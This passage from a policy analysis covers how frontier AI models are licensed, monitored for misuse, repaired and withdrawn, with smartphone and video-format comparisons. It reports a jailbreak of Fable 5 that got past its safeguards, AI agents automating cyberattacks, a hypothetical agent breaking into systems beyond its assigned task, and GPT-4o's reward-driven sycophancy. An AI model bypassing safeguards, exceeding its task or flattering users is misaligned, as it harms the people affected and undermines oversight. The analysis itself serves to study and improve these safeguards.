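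Developers have staged access to their models since at least 2019, when OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. Some security researchers with access say they don't understand what kind of access they have or how freely they can test the model.

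The choice of members affects safety as well as fairness. A hospital or a small country's electricity company outside the programme may run software with flaws that members already know about, and it then depends on those members to publish fixes. A developer that picks the members also gains power over which companies are best defended. The US government can override the developer's choices, as it did with the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

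Unauthorised people can still gain access to a model that is restricted to a short list of customers. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had done so with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Each approved organisation has employees and contractors, so even a programme with fifty members may have to trust thousands of people. Flow-down terms and audits are still necessary, though they are much easier to enforce on fifty organisations than on a million.

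Restricting the best model also doesn't stop attackers from using weaker ones that anyone can buy. RUSI cites Anthropic's own account of a late-2025 operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of its attacks on about thirty targets. Some open-weight models have also come close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, although closed models remained better at the hardest kinds of exploitation. A limited-access programme therefore gives defenders a head start of uncertain length, and how much it helps depends on how many flaws they repair in that time.

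## Who is able to see misuse

A developer can cut off a harmful customer only after someone notices the harm. If the developer can read the traffic, it sees requests from many customers and may recognise an attack it has seen before. The company deploying the model knows who its users are and what is normal for them. A developer that runs its own consumer app has both kinds of knowledge. Licensing splits this knowledge between companies, and in 2026 developers, cloud firms and business customers argued over how much the developer should still see.

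### Patterns and context

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email telling a company's accounts department that a supplier has changed its bank details. The supplier's clerk or a fraudster might send exactly the same email. A deployer that sells software to the supplier can check whether the sender works there, but the model's developer usually can't.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used cases like this to argue, in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, that whether an answer is harmful depends largely on context the model doesn't have. The dangerous part of a phishing email, for example, is often a link or attachment that the model never sees. They concluded that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email filters.

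This seems to favour licensing, because a specialised deployer often has the most context. A computer security firm knows which of its employees have a client's permission to attack the client's network. But the essay mainly argues against relying on the model to refuse. A developer that keeps records of each account also works outside the model, and it sees far more than a single request.

Context also matters less for some harms than for others. Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious, so a developer can refuse nearly all such requests without knowing who is asking.

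AI agents have weakened the argument further since 2024. An agent can carry out much of an attack itself, so more of the evidence passes through whoever hosts the model. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) describes an operation Anthropic reported in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A host that could compare the sessions would have had a good chance of recognising the attack without knowing the user's name.

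Deployers have to use the context they have. Anthropic advises its API customers to have staff review flagged prompts and to restrict or remove users who often break the rules. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' conduct. The maker of the Kumma teddy bear had enough context, because it knew that its users were children, but it still sold a toy that talked about sex.

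### Why joined records help

An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer can gain from keeping records. Suppose it has a million accounts, 10 of which belong to people preparing a cyberattack, and each account makes 20 requests a week. An automated filter flags 30 percent of the attackers' requests and mistakenly flags 2 percent of honest users' requests.

If the developer looks at each request separately and then deletes it, the filter flags about 60 requests from attackers and 400,000 from honest users. Only about one flag in 6,700 is correct, so the developer can't reasonably act on any single flag.

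If the developer keeps a week of records, it can count the flags on each account. An attacker collects 6 on average and an honest user 0.4. The filter is as unreliable as before, but it rarely flags the same honest user six times. By investigating every account with at least six flags, the developer would find about 6 of the 10 attackers and wrongly suspect only about 2 honest users.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms about attackers | Alarms about honest users |
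|---|---|---|
| Any flagged request | 60 | 400,000 |
| Six flags on one account in a week | 6 | 2 |
| Six flags, with ten times as many honest accounts | 6 | 20 |
| Six flags, with 1,000 security professionals among the million | 6 | 586 |

False alarms increase with the number of honest accounts, as the third row shows, and with the number of requests each account makes. An honest user who makes 200 requests a week has a 21 percent chance of getting six flags, so the developer would have to set a higher threshold for heavy users.

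The last row shows why the developer still needs the deployer. Security professionals test defences for a living, and in this example the filter flags 30 percent of their requests, the same rate as for attackers. More records of the same kind wouldn't help the developer tell the two groups apart, but the professionals' employers could probably do so in minutes.

A small deployer would struggle to find attackers without the developer's help. An app maker with 5,000 of these users would have only a 5 percent chance of having an attacker among them, so it would have little opportunity to learn what an attack looks like.

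The developer may not be able to tell the app maker's users apart. If all 5,000 share one account, the developer sees only their combined flags. Honest users produce about 2,000 a week, and that total varies by dozens, so six more from an attacker wouldn't stand out. To count flags for each person, the developer needs the app maker to attach a user identifier to every request, though this can be a random number rather than a name.

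### The 2026 dispute over retention

Until June 2026, Anthropic couldn't look for patterns of misuse among customers of Amazon's Bedrock. Prompts and answers for every Claude model before Fable 5 had stayed inside Amazon's systems, where Anthropic never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The promise that this data would stay there had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews.

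From its release on 9 June, every platform that offered Fable 5 had to keep prompts and answers for 30 days under the policy in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic argued that its systems could detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by examining many requests together. Its employees couldn't normally read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

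The policy changed nothing for users of Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. In effect, Anthropic was asking for the same visibility into its licensed channels as it had into its own products. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained in Securosis that this turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

Other customers had more practical objections. One healthcare user quoted by InfoQ had the legally required contract for sharing patients' records with Amazon, but not with Anthropic. A German user called the new rule a "deal breaker". Amazon had also introduced the data-sharing setting the same minute it released the model, without warning customers' security teams. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5.

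The original arrangement lasted only three days on Bedrock before the US government ordered the model off sale. After it returned, companies that refused to let anyone keep their data could still use the older Opus 4.8. That was a reasonable outcome for safety, since Anthropic wanted closer monitoring only of more dangerous models. But these companies could also switch to a rival with looser data requirements.

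On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse without letting its staff read customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group for large banks and other critical companies. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the group's president, Scott DePasquale, said one of the questions they had to settle was "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

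*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the announcement as a retreat after pressure from businesses. The retreat was only partial because, as The Stack pointed out, customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor, although they could now store it in their own cloud accounts.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. For some of its largest customers, this suspended a safeguard that Anthropic had treated as essential in June. AWS says the exception lasts until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock.

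The risk was probably modest, because these were known companies and Anthropic's filters still checked each request. But a trustworthy company can have its credentials stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which also offered the exception, described such thefts as hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

For other Bedrock customers, Amazon had replaced data sharing with its own review by the launch of Fable 5.1, according to HKU SPACE's copy of Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. The change also covers customers who had agreed to sharing in June, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

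Reviewing the traffic lets Amazon see activity that no single developer can, because it also hosts OpenAI's models. In principle, it could notice that one customer was using Claude for part of an attack and an OpenAI model for the rest. However, AWS stores OpenAI traffic only when a filter has flagged it, whereas it stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption.

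Both new systems are now in use. Anthropic opened a public beta of its system to eligible customers on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). It works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Pogorelec reported that Microsoft's would follow soon. OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September and now lists Private Safety Processing as an option in its developer documentation.

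### How the new systems work

In both systems, the customer controls the stored conversations, while software searches them for patterns of misuse that checking single requests would miss. The table draws on Anthropic's announcement, Pogorelec's account of the beta, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| Step | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
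|---|---|---|
| 1. Check each request | Automated filters | Automated filters |
| 2. Store prompts and answers | In the customer's own cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing storage on its own servers |
| 3. Encrypt them | The customer can hold the keys | The customer controls the keys, including for storage at OpenAI |
| 4. Search for patterns | Software run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on their own services | Software run by OpenAI |
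| 5. Alert the customer | A "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers | A full alert |
| 6. Inform the developer | The customer reports back after its review | OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert |
| 7. Decide what to do | The customer's security team investigates | OpenAI can take action, and the customer can appeal |

Suppose an engineer at a bank tells an agent to fix a slow database, and over several sessions the agent starts breaking into other systems to finish the task. Under Anthropic's design, the software finds the pattern in the bank's stored records and alerts the bank's security team, without anyone at Anthropic reading the records or conversations. The team looks up the conversations, sees that the engineer never asked for the break-ins, and stops the agent.

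With OpenAI's design, the bank could investigate in the same way, but OpenAI would also learn that one of its customers had triggered, say, a severe cybersecurity alert. OpenAI might restrict the bank's access before the team finished. The bank could then choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations and explain what happened.

The customer's keys don't hide the data from the monitoring software, which has to read the conversations to search them. Privacy therefore depends on the software passing on only what the company has promised. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes using technical means to prove how a system handles data, including the confidential computing that Apple uses for Siri. Tetali also lists open problems, such as how to handle appeals, security incidents and software updates.

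Software updates illustrate the difficulty. A developer that learns of a new kind of attack will want to update its monitoring software at once, but a bank's security team may want to inspect every change to a program that reads the bank's data.

It is also unclear how much the developer can still see across customers. Anthropic's software can compare a customer's sessions and accounts over time, but the announcement doesn't explain whether it can compare different customers' records. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the whole process stays inside the cloud firm's systems. If no one can combine the records, the developer loses some of its advantage over a single deployer.

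These limits apply only to some users. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the system doesn't cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, which never had zero retention. Ordinary monitoring also continues for businesses that haven't applied for special treatment, since OpenAI keeps logs of their API use for up to 30 days by default. This division seems sensible because a developer knows much less about someone who signed up with a credit card than about a large bank.

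### When the customer is the suspect

A customer's own staff are often the best people to review an alert. If someone is using stolen credentials, the customer wants to stop them and can find out which account is affected. The same is true if an employee is secretly misusing the model, unless that employee also handles the alerts.

But if the customer itself is behind the misuse, Anthropic's system sends the alert to the suspect, who can dismiss it as a false alarm, and Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations to check. The announcement doesn't describe any alert that reaches Anthropic without going through the customer first.

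Anthropic has other protections. It decides which companies are eligible, its filters can still refuse individual requests, and it can withdraw the temporary zero-retention arrangement in response to misuse. These measures should work well against a careless company and less well against one that passed the checks and intends harm, though probably few of the banks and hospitals that wanted the system intend any.

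OpenAI's system handles this case better because OpenAI receives a signal even if the customer would rather it didn't. But the signal contains only the type of activity and its severity, which may be the same for a criminal and for a firm that tests its clients' defences. In the example with 1,000 security professionals, a developer that cut off every account with six flags would be wrong about 99 percent of the time.

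OpenAI's documentation describes a measure called Safety Retention, which lets the company withdraw zero retention for particular models from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. After notifying the customer in writing, OpenAI may keep the content that its filters flag and have staff read it. The notice protects honest customers from secret inspection, but it also alerts dishonest ones that they are under suspicion.

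American law requires companies to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for its staff to check, even for customers with zero retention. Lawmakers could extend this approach to signs of a biological attack. But judging text is harder than recognising an illegal image, and a vague rule could expose a lot of legitimate research to strangers.

Longer chains of intermediaries make it harder to decide who should receive an alert. Anthropic lets some companies that build products on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers. If a law firm uses such a product, the software company may have promised never to read the firm's documents. Alerting the software company might then achieve little, while alerting the law firm would let a possible suspect decide how to respond. Anthropic says it is still working on support for products of this kind.

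A vertically integrated developer has fewer of these problems with consumers, because it can usually read their conversations and close their accounts. But a bank that buys the developer's own product will ask for the same privacy it would want under a licence. Anthropic's system covers both the cloud services and Claude Enterprise, a first-party product.

### What outsiders can see

People outside these companies usually see neither the traffic nor the context. They can buy a finished product and test it, as PIRG did with the teddy bear, but testing doesn't show how often real users are harmed, so they depend on what the companies publish about that.

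Developers publish little about misuse of their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues found that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 a year earlier. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

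The index measures what developers disclose, so a developer that carefully monitors how customers use its model could still score low if it doesn't publish what it finds. But a developer that licenses its model with zero retention may have no complete usage figures to publish, and some of the information will be in the records of cloud firms and app makers that the index doesn't score.

A developer doesn't become more open by running its own products. xAI and Midjourney, which sells an image generator directly to the public, scored lowest, at 14 each. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Three companies are too few to show that licensing leads to openness, but business customers, unlike most consumers, can refuse to sign a contract until they get the documents they want.

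## How fast a fault is repaired everywhere

After someone discovers a fault in a model, the repair still has to reach everyone who uses it. Patch latency, the total time this takes, is the sum of four delays:

1. Noticing: word of the fault has to reach a firm that can repair it.
2. Fixing: that firm has to find a repair and test it.
3. Distributing: the repair has to get to every server or device that runs the model.
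4. Adopting: each customer has to start using the repaired version.

Licensing can lengthen the time it takes the developer to learn of a fault. A nurse who gets a wrong dose from a medical app will complain to the app maker, which has to work out whether its own software or the model was at fault before it tells the developer. Complaints about a first-party product go straight to the developer. But licensing also brings in more firms that look for faults, including some that are very good at it. Researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude, found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026.

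Developing a fix takes about as long whether a developer licenses its model widely or integrates it vertically, although a developer with many licensees has more products that the fix might break. Distributing the fix is almost instant if the developer runs the servers, but can be slow if licensees hold the weights. When the developer hosts a model for licensees, most of the delay is in adoption, because many business customers don't want the model to change.

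### Repairs that a developer can make from a distance

The quickest repairs don't change the model's weights. The developer can add or tighten a filter, usually a smaller AI model that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. It can also change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. If neither is enough, the developer can retrain the model or withdraw it. The times in this table are rough guesses.

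| Repair | Time to make | Reach under a hosted licence | Reach under a weight-transfer licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter | Hours to weeks | Every customer at once if the developer runs the servers; otherwise the cloud firm must install it | Each licensee must install it, and can remove it |
| Changed instructions | Hours | Only products whose instructions the developer writes | Each licensee must change its own |
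| Retrained model | Weeks to months | Available to everyone at once, but customers may stay on the old version for months | Each licensee must install the new weights and stop using the old ones |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Every customer | The developer can end the contract but can't delete the copies |

App makers usually write their own system prompts, so a developer that fixes its chatbot by changing the chatbot's instructions may leave the same fault in every app other firms have built on the model.

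### A rollback inside one company

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair almost day by day.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' comments and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the bad behaviour. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it was trying not to cause new problems. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that free users had the old version back and paying users were still waiting, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains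 what went wrong* reported.

The faulty version was therefore in full use for about four days. OpenAI took roughly half of that time to notice the problem. Adopting the fix took no time because users didn't have to do anything. A developer that licenses its model to hundreds of independent app makers could hardly match that.

The checks before release had worked much less well. OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

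The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had been positive. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good.

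Vertical integration helped cause the fault as well as repair it. OpenAI learned of the problem within days through its direct link to users, but that link had also supplied the ratings that contributed to the problem. Because OpenAI could change the product for everyone at once, its mistake reached everyone within two days. A hospital whose software used a dated version of GPT-4o, such as the one from November 2024, would not have received the April update.

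### Customers who want a model that stays the same

Business customers often pin a model, meaning they choose a dated version and use it until they decide to switch. They do this mainly because testing a new version is expensive. Suppose a hospital's software gives the right answer in 480 of 500 past cases, and a new model gets 490 right. The new model might have corrected 15 old errors and made 5 new ones, and the hospital needs to identify those 5 before any doctor relies on it.

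A Google Cloud customer gave a similar reason in *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a post on Google's developer forum. The customer's system used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even a minor change in the answers put the whole system at risk.

Sellers accommodate such customers for a time. On Azure, Microsoft keeps the weights of a generally available model fixed and promises that security patches to the software around it won't affect its answers. But old models occupy chips that new models need, so every seller eventually retires them. The table combines rules from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Microsoft, AWS's *Model lifecycle* and Google Cloud. The Azure and Google Cloud rules date from May 2026.

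| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to a customer who does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Azure | Date normally set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Microsoft moves standard customers to the replacement unless they have opted out |
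| Bedrock, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for the rest | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud | Google announces a date after releasing the next stable version | Requests fail, unless the customer chose a name that always leads to the newest version |

These periods needn't delay an urgent repair. OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons, and Amazon accepts the same exception for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock. Microsoft can order an emergency retirement. The long periods matter more for less urgent faults. For example, an old model that agrees a little too readily with a deluded user may stay in some apps for months after the developer has a better one.

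Sellers don't always keep to the usual periods for retiring models. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API after three months instead of six, and gave no reason in its schedule. Google postponed the retirement of an image model from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. For older models on Bedrock, the developer can raise the price during the last months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. A higher price encourages customers to move to another model without cutting anyone off.

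The same model can be withdrawn from different channels at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving users two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft retired the August 2024 version on Azure on 31 March and moved standard customers to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's API will offer that version until 14 January 2027. Under Microsoft's schedule, Azure customers who had retrained it could keep using their versions until October 2027, almost 20 months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

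A developer can't always decide when its models are retired. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude where they operate it, so Anthropic may need both firms' cooperation to remove an old version from every channel.

Consumers resist change too. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it after some paying users said they preferred it and needed more time. An integrated developer can move all its users to a new model at once, but it may lose customers by doing so.

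### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with and without its strongest safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it withdrew both from all customers worldwide.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The US government used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

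The withdrawal was much broader than the order required because Anthropic knew too little about its end users. A bank could have said which of its employees were American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

The order followed the report by Amazon's researchers. They had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was not dangerous, because several less capable models found the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

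Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

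A cautious official could still defend the order. On 12 June, it was unclear how far the technique could go, and Anthropic could reverse the suspension of a hosted model after a false alarm, unlike an attack on a hospital, which nobody can undo. This argument best supports a short pause while experts examine the evidence. It does less to justify a suspension that lasted more than two weeks, or a letter that didn't tell Anthropic what the specific concern was.

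The government allowed the models back in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards, presumably because officials found it easier to approve a short list of known organisations than the general public. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

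Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every intermediary at once, but it restored the model to its own platforms first, on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under similar restrictions on 26 June. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI, at the administration's request, offered the model only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default and that it expected a wider release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were choosing companies one by one, without a law or any oversight. By 7 August, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed GPT-5.6 Sol among its general-purpose models.

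A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before anyone notices it. If OpenAI had given the April 2025 update to 1 percent of ChatGPT's users for a week, the experts who doubted it might have had time to persuade the company. But a release to twenty companies with security teams would probably not reveal that a model flatters lonely teenagers, because those companies are a poor sample of the public.

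Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A customer who had pinned Fable 5 therefore got back the same weights but a product that behaved differently. This kind of repair avoids the adoption delay entirely, but it changes the product for customers who thought they had a fixed model.

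Because the model was offline, nobody was exposed to the fault while Anthropic worked on it. But most users of Fable 5 lost access to it for about 19 days, and the network defenders who had Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks. The damage was probably modest because customers had had only three days to build on the new models. Withdrawing a model after two years, when thousands of products depended on it, would do far more harm.

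If licensees had held the weights, the government would have had to find each one and order it to stop, and a licensee abroad might have refused. Even with a hosted model, the order did not affect OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be rated by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. A shared scale could help developers learn of jailbreaks sooner, since a cloud firm that finds one would know how urgently to report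 it. It would also give governments a better basis than guesswork for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

### Android phones and iPhones

Smartphones provide a much longer record of what happens when repairs pass through other firms. Apple writes the iPhone's software and sends updates directly to users. Google writes Android, but most phone makers adapt it for their own devices, often with code from a chip maker. Mobile carriers may also want to test an update before it goes out. Android's arrangement is closer to a weight-transfer licence than to a hosted one, because each phone maker has its own copy of the software.

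Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security metrics for the Android ecosystem*, checked 20,400 Android devices against a list of 11 critical vulnerabilities. On average, 87.7 percent of the devices were exposed to at least one. The researchers also scored phone makers out of 10, using the formula

4f + 3u + 6/(1 + e^m)

where f is the share of a maker's devices with no known critical vulnerability, u is the share that run the latest version of Android, and m is the number of vulnerabilities that the maker hasn't fixed on any device. The constant e is about 2.718. A maker with half its devices free of vulnerabilities, 40 percent of them on the latest version and one vulnerability left unfixed would score 2 + 1.2 + 1.6, or 4.8.

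Android as a whole scored 2.87 out of 10. Google's Nexus phones did best, at 5.17, according to App Developer Magazine's *New Study by University of Cambridge Show 87 Percent of Android Devices* (2015), and LG led the other makers with 3.97. Companies such as LG built the Nexus phones, but Google controlled the updates. The higher Nexus score suggests that control by the software's developer made repairs faster even when another firm made the hardware. Still, 5.17 is a poor score, so control alone didn't solve the problem.

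The study is limited as evidence about harm because its devices belonged to volunteers, who may not be typical, and an exposed phone isn't necessarily attacked. Google could also block malicious apps through its app store, which protected many phones that never received the repair itself. A developer's filter does much the same for a hosted model. But the app store's protection was incomplete, and some flaws in Android's design took about five years to fix across its phones.

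Thomas and colleagues hypothesized that Apple's approach is more secure, but they did not measure iPhones. Adoption figures support part of this hypothesis. In June 2025, Apple reported that 82 percent of iPhones ran iOS 18, which was then almost nine months old. Google's figures for April 2025 show that only 4.5 percent of Android devices ran Android 15, which was about six months old. The comparison exaggerates the difference in security because phone makers also send security fixes to older versions of Android.

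Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Android Security Updates*, directly measured how long those repairs took on American phones between 2015 and 2019. Phone makers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release a security update, and users took a median of 11 more days to install it. The delay depended on the combination of maker and carrier. The study covered only phones that still received updates, so the figures leave out the worst cases.

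Google meanwhile took back some control over updates. Project Treble, which arrived with Android 8 in 2017, put a stable interface between Android and the chip maker's code, so a phone maker could install a new version of Android without waiting for the chip maker to rewrite that code. Project Mainline, introduced with Android 10 in 2019, turned some parts of the system into modules that Google can update through its app store without the phone maker or carrier having to do anything.

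Jones and colleagues found that security updates reached Treble phones seven days sooner on average, though the average delay was still 19 days. Mainline removes the delay caused by intermediaries, but only for the modules it covers.

An AI developer could write something like Mainline into a weight-transfer licence by requiring the licensee to run a safety filter that the developer updates directly. A dishonest licensee could remove the filter, but an honest but slow one would no longer delay the repair. The developer has to arrange this before it hands over the weights. With DVDs, nobody could replace the leaked keys in players that people had already bought.

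### Counting the people exposed

One way to compare the arrangements is to multiply the number of users by the days each is exposed to a fault. Suppose 500 million people use products built on one model, about as many as Neowin reported for OpenAI at the time of the GPT-4o rollback. Suppose also that the developer takes four days to notice and repair a fault under either arrangement, and that users of a first-party product get the repair at once.

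Suppose that with hosted licences, half of the users have apps that always run the newest version, and the other half have apps whose makers pin a version and take 60 days to switch to a new one. With weight-transfer licences, every change arrives 24 days later than it would with hosted licences, which is the median delay that Jones and colleagues found for phone makers and carriers. The table gives total exposure in billions of user-days, counted from the release of a faulty update or the discovery of an old fault.

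| Kind of fault | First-party product | Hosted licences | Weight-transfer licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update that the developer reverses | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| An old fault that a filter can fix | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| An old fault that needs a new model | 2 | 17 | 29 |

In the first row, slow adoption protects people because the developer reverses the update before many of them receive it. The GPT-4o update was this kind of fault. In the second row, a hosted licence does as well as a first-party product, as long as the developer can update the filter on every server.

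Integration has a large advantage over hosted licences only in the third row. If each user-day carried a 1 in 100 million chance of serious harm, the fault would seriously harm about 20 people through a first-party product and 170 through hosted licences. Most of that difference comes from the 60 days before app makers move. If they moved within a week, the hosted total would fall from 17 billion user-days to 3.75 billion.

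The developer could also withdraw the old version on the fourth day. This would reduce the hosted total to 2, but 250 million people might then have no working app for up to 60 days. That may be acceptable for a companion chatbot, but for software that checks prescriptions, the outage could hurt more people than the fault.

An attacker needs only one product that still has the fault, so counting users is the wrong way to measure the risk of deliberate misuse. If 100 app makers each had an independent 95 percent chance of installing a repair within a week, the chance that at least one had not done so would be more than 99 percent, and an attacker could look for that one. A developer that hosts the model can set a deadline for the repair and cut off any app maker that misses it, but a developer that has handed over the weights can only send reminders or go to court.

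## What past technology contests show

Phones are a recent example of one company keeping a technology to itself while a rival lets other firms sell its version. Several older contests of this kind are over, so we can compare who won the market with what went wrong for users. For each one, it helps to ask who licensed the technology to whom, who controlled quality, and who could repair a failure.

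### Sponsors and providers

A platform is a technology that other products depend on, such as a games console or an operating system. *Opening Platforms* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008) describes four roles in a platform. Sponsors develop the technology, and providers supply it to users. Complementors make the games, films or programs that work with it, and end users buy the result. Each role can be open to many firms or closed.

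Two of these roles, sponsor and provider, give a simple way to sort the contests:

| | One provider | Many providers |
|---|---|---|
| One sponsor | Proprietary: the Atari and Nintendo consoles; the Macintosh before 1995 and after 1997 | Licensing: VHS, Betamax, the 3DO console, Microsoft Windows; the Macintosh from 1995 to 1997 |
| Several sponsors | Joint venture: none of these cases | Shared: DVD and Blu-ray discs, the IBM-compatible PC |

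The sponsor of a frontier model is its developer. The provider is whoever runs the model for customers, which may be the developer or a cloud firm. App makers are complementors. A vertically integrated developer is the only provider and also makes most of the apps.

Eisenmann and colleagues argue that platforms tend to move towards a mix of centralized control over the technology and many firms serving users. Hosted licences already look like this. If the argument applies to AI, developers that keep everything in-house and developers that hand over their weights will both feel commercial pressure to move towards hosted licensing. Hosted licensing would then become common whether or not it was safe.

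### VHS and Betamax

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in Japan in the spring of 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in October 1976. Tapes for one machine didn't work in the other. Both companies licensed their formats, though people often remember the contest as one between a closed format and an open one. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992) found in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* that JVC was much better at recruiting licensees.

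Sony was already preparing its factories when it showed Betamax to possible partners in 1974, so it had little room to change the design for them. The American television maker RCA thought Betamax's one-hour recording time was too short. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused, apparently because it still hoped to win over Matsushita, a much larger manufacturer. Sony was also unwilling to build recorders for other firms to sell under their own names.

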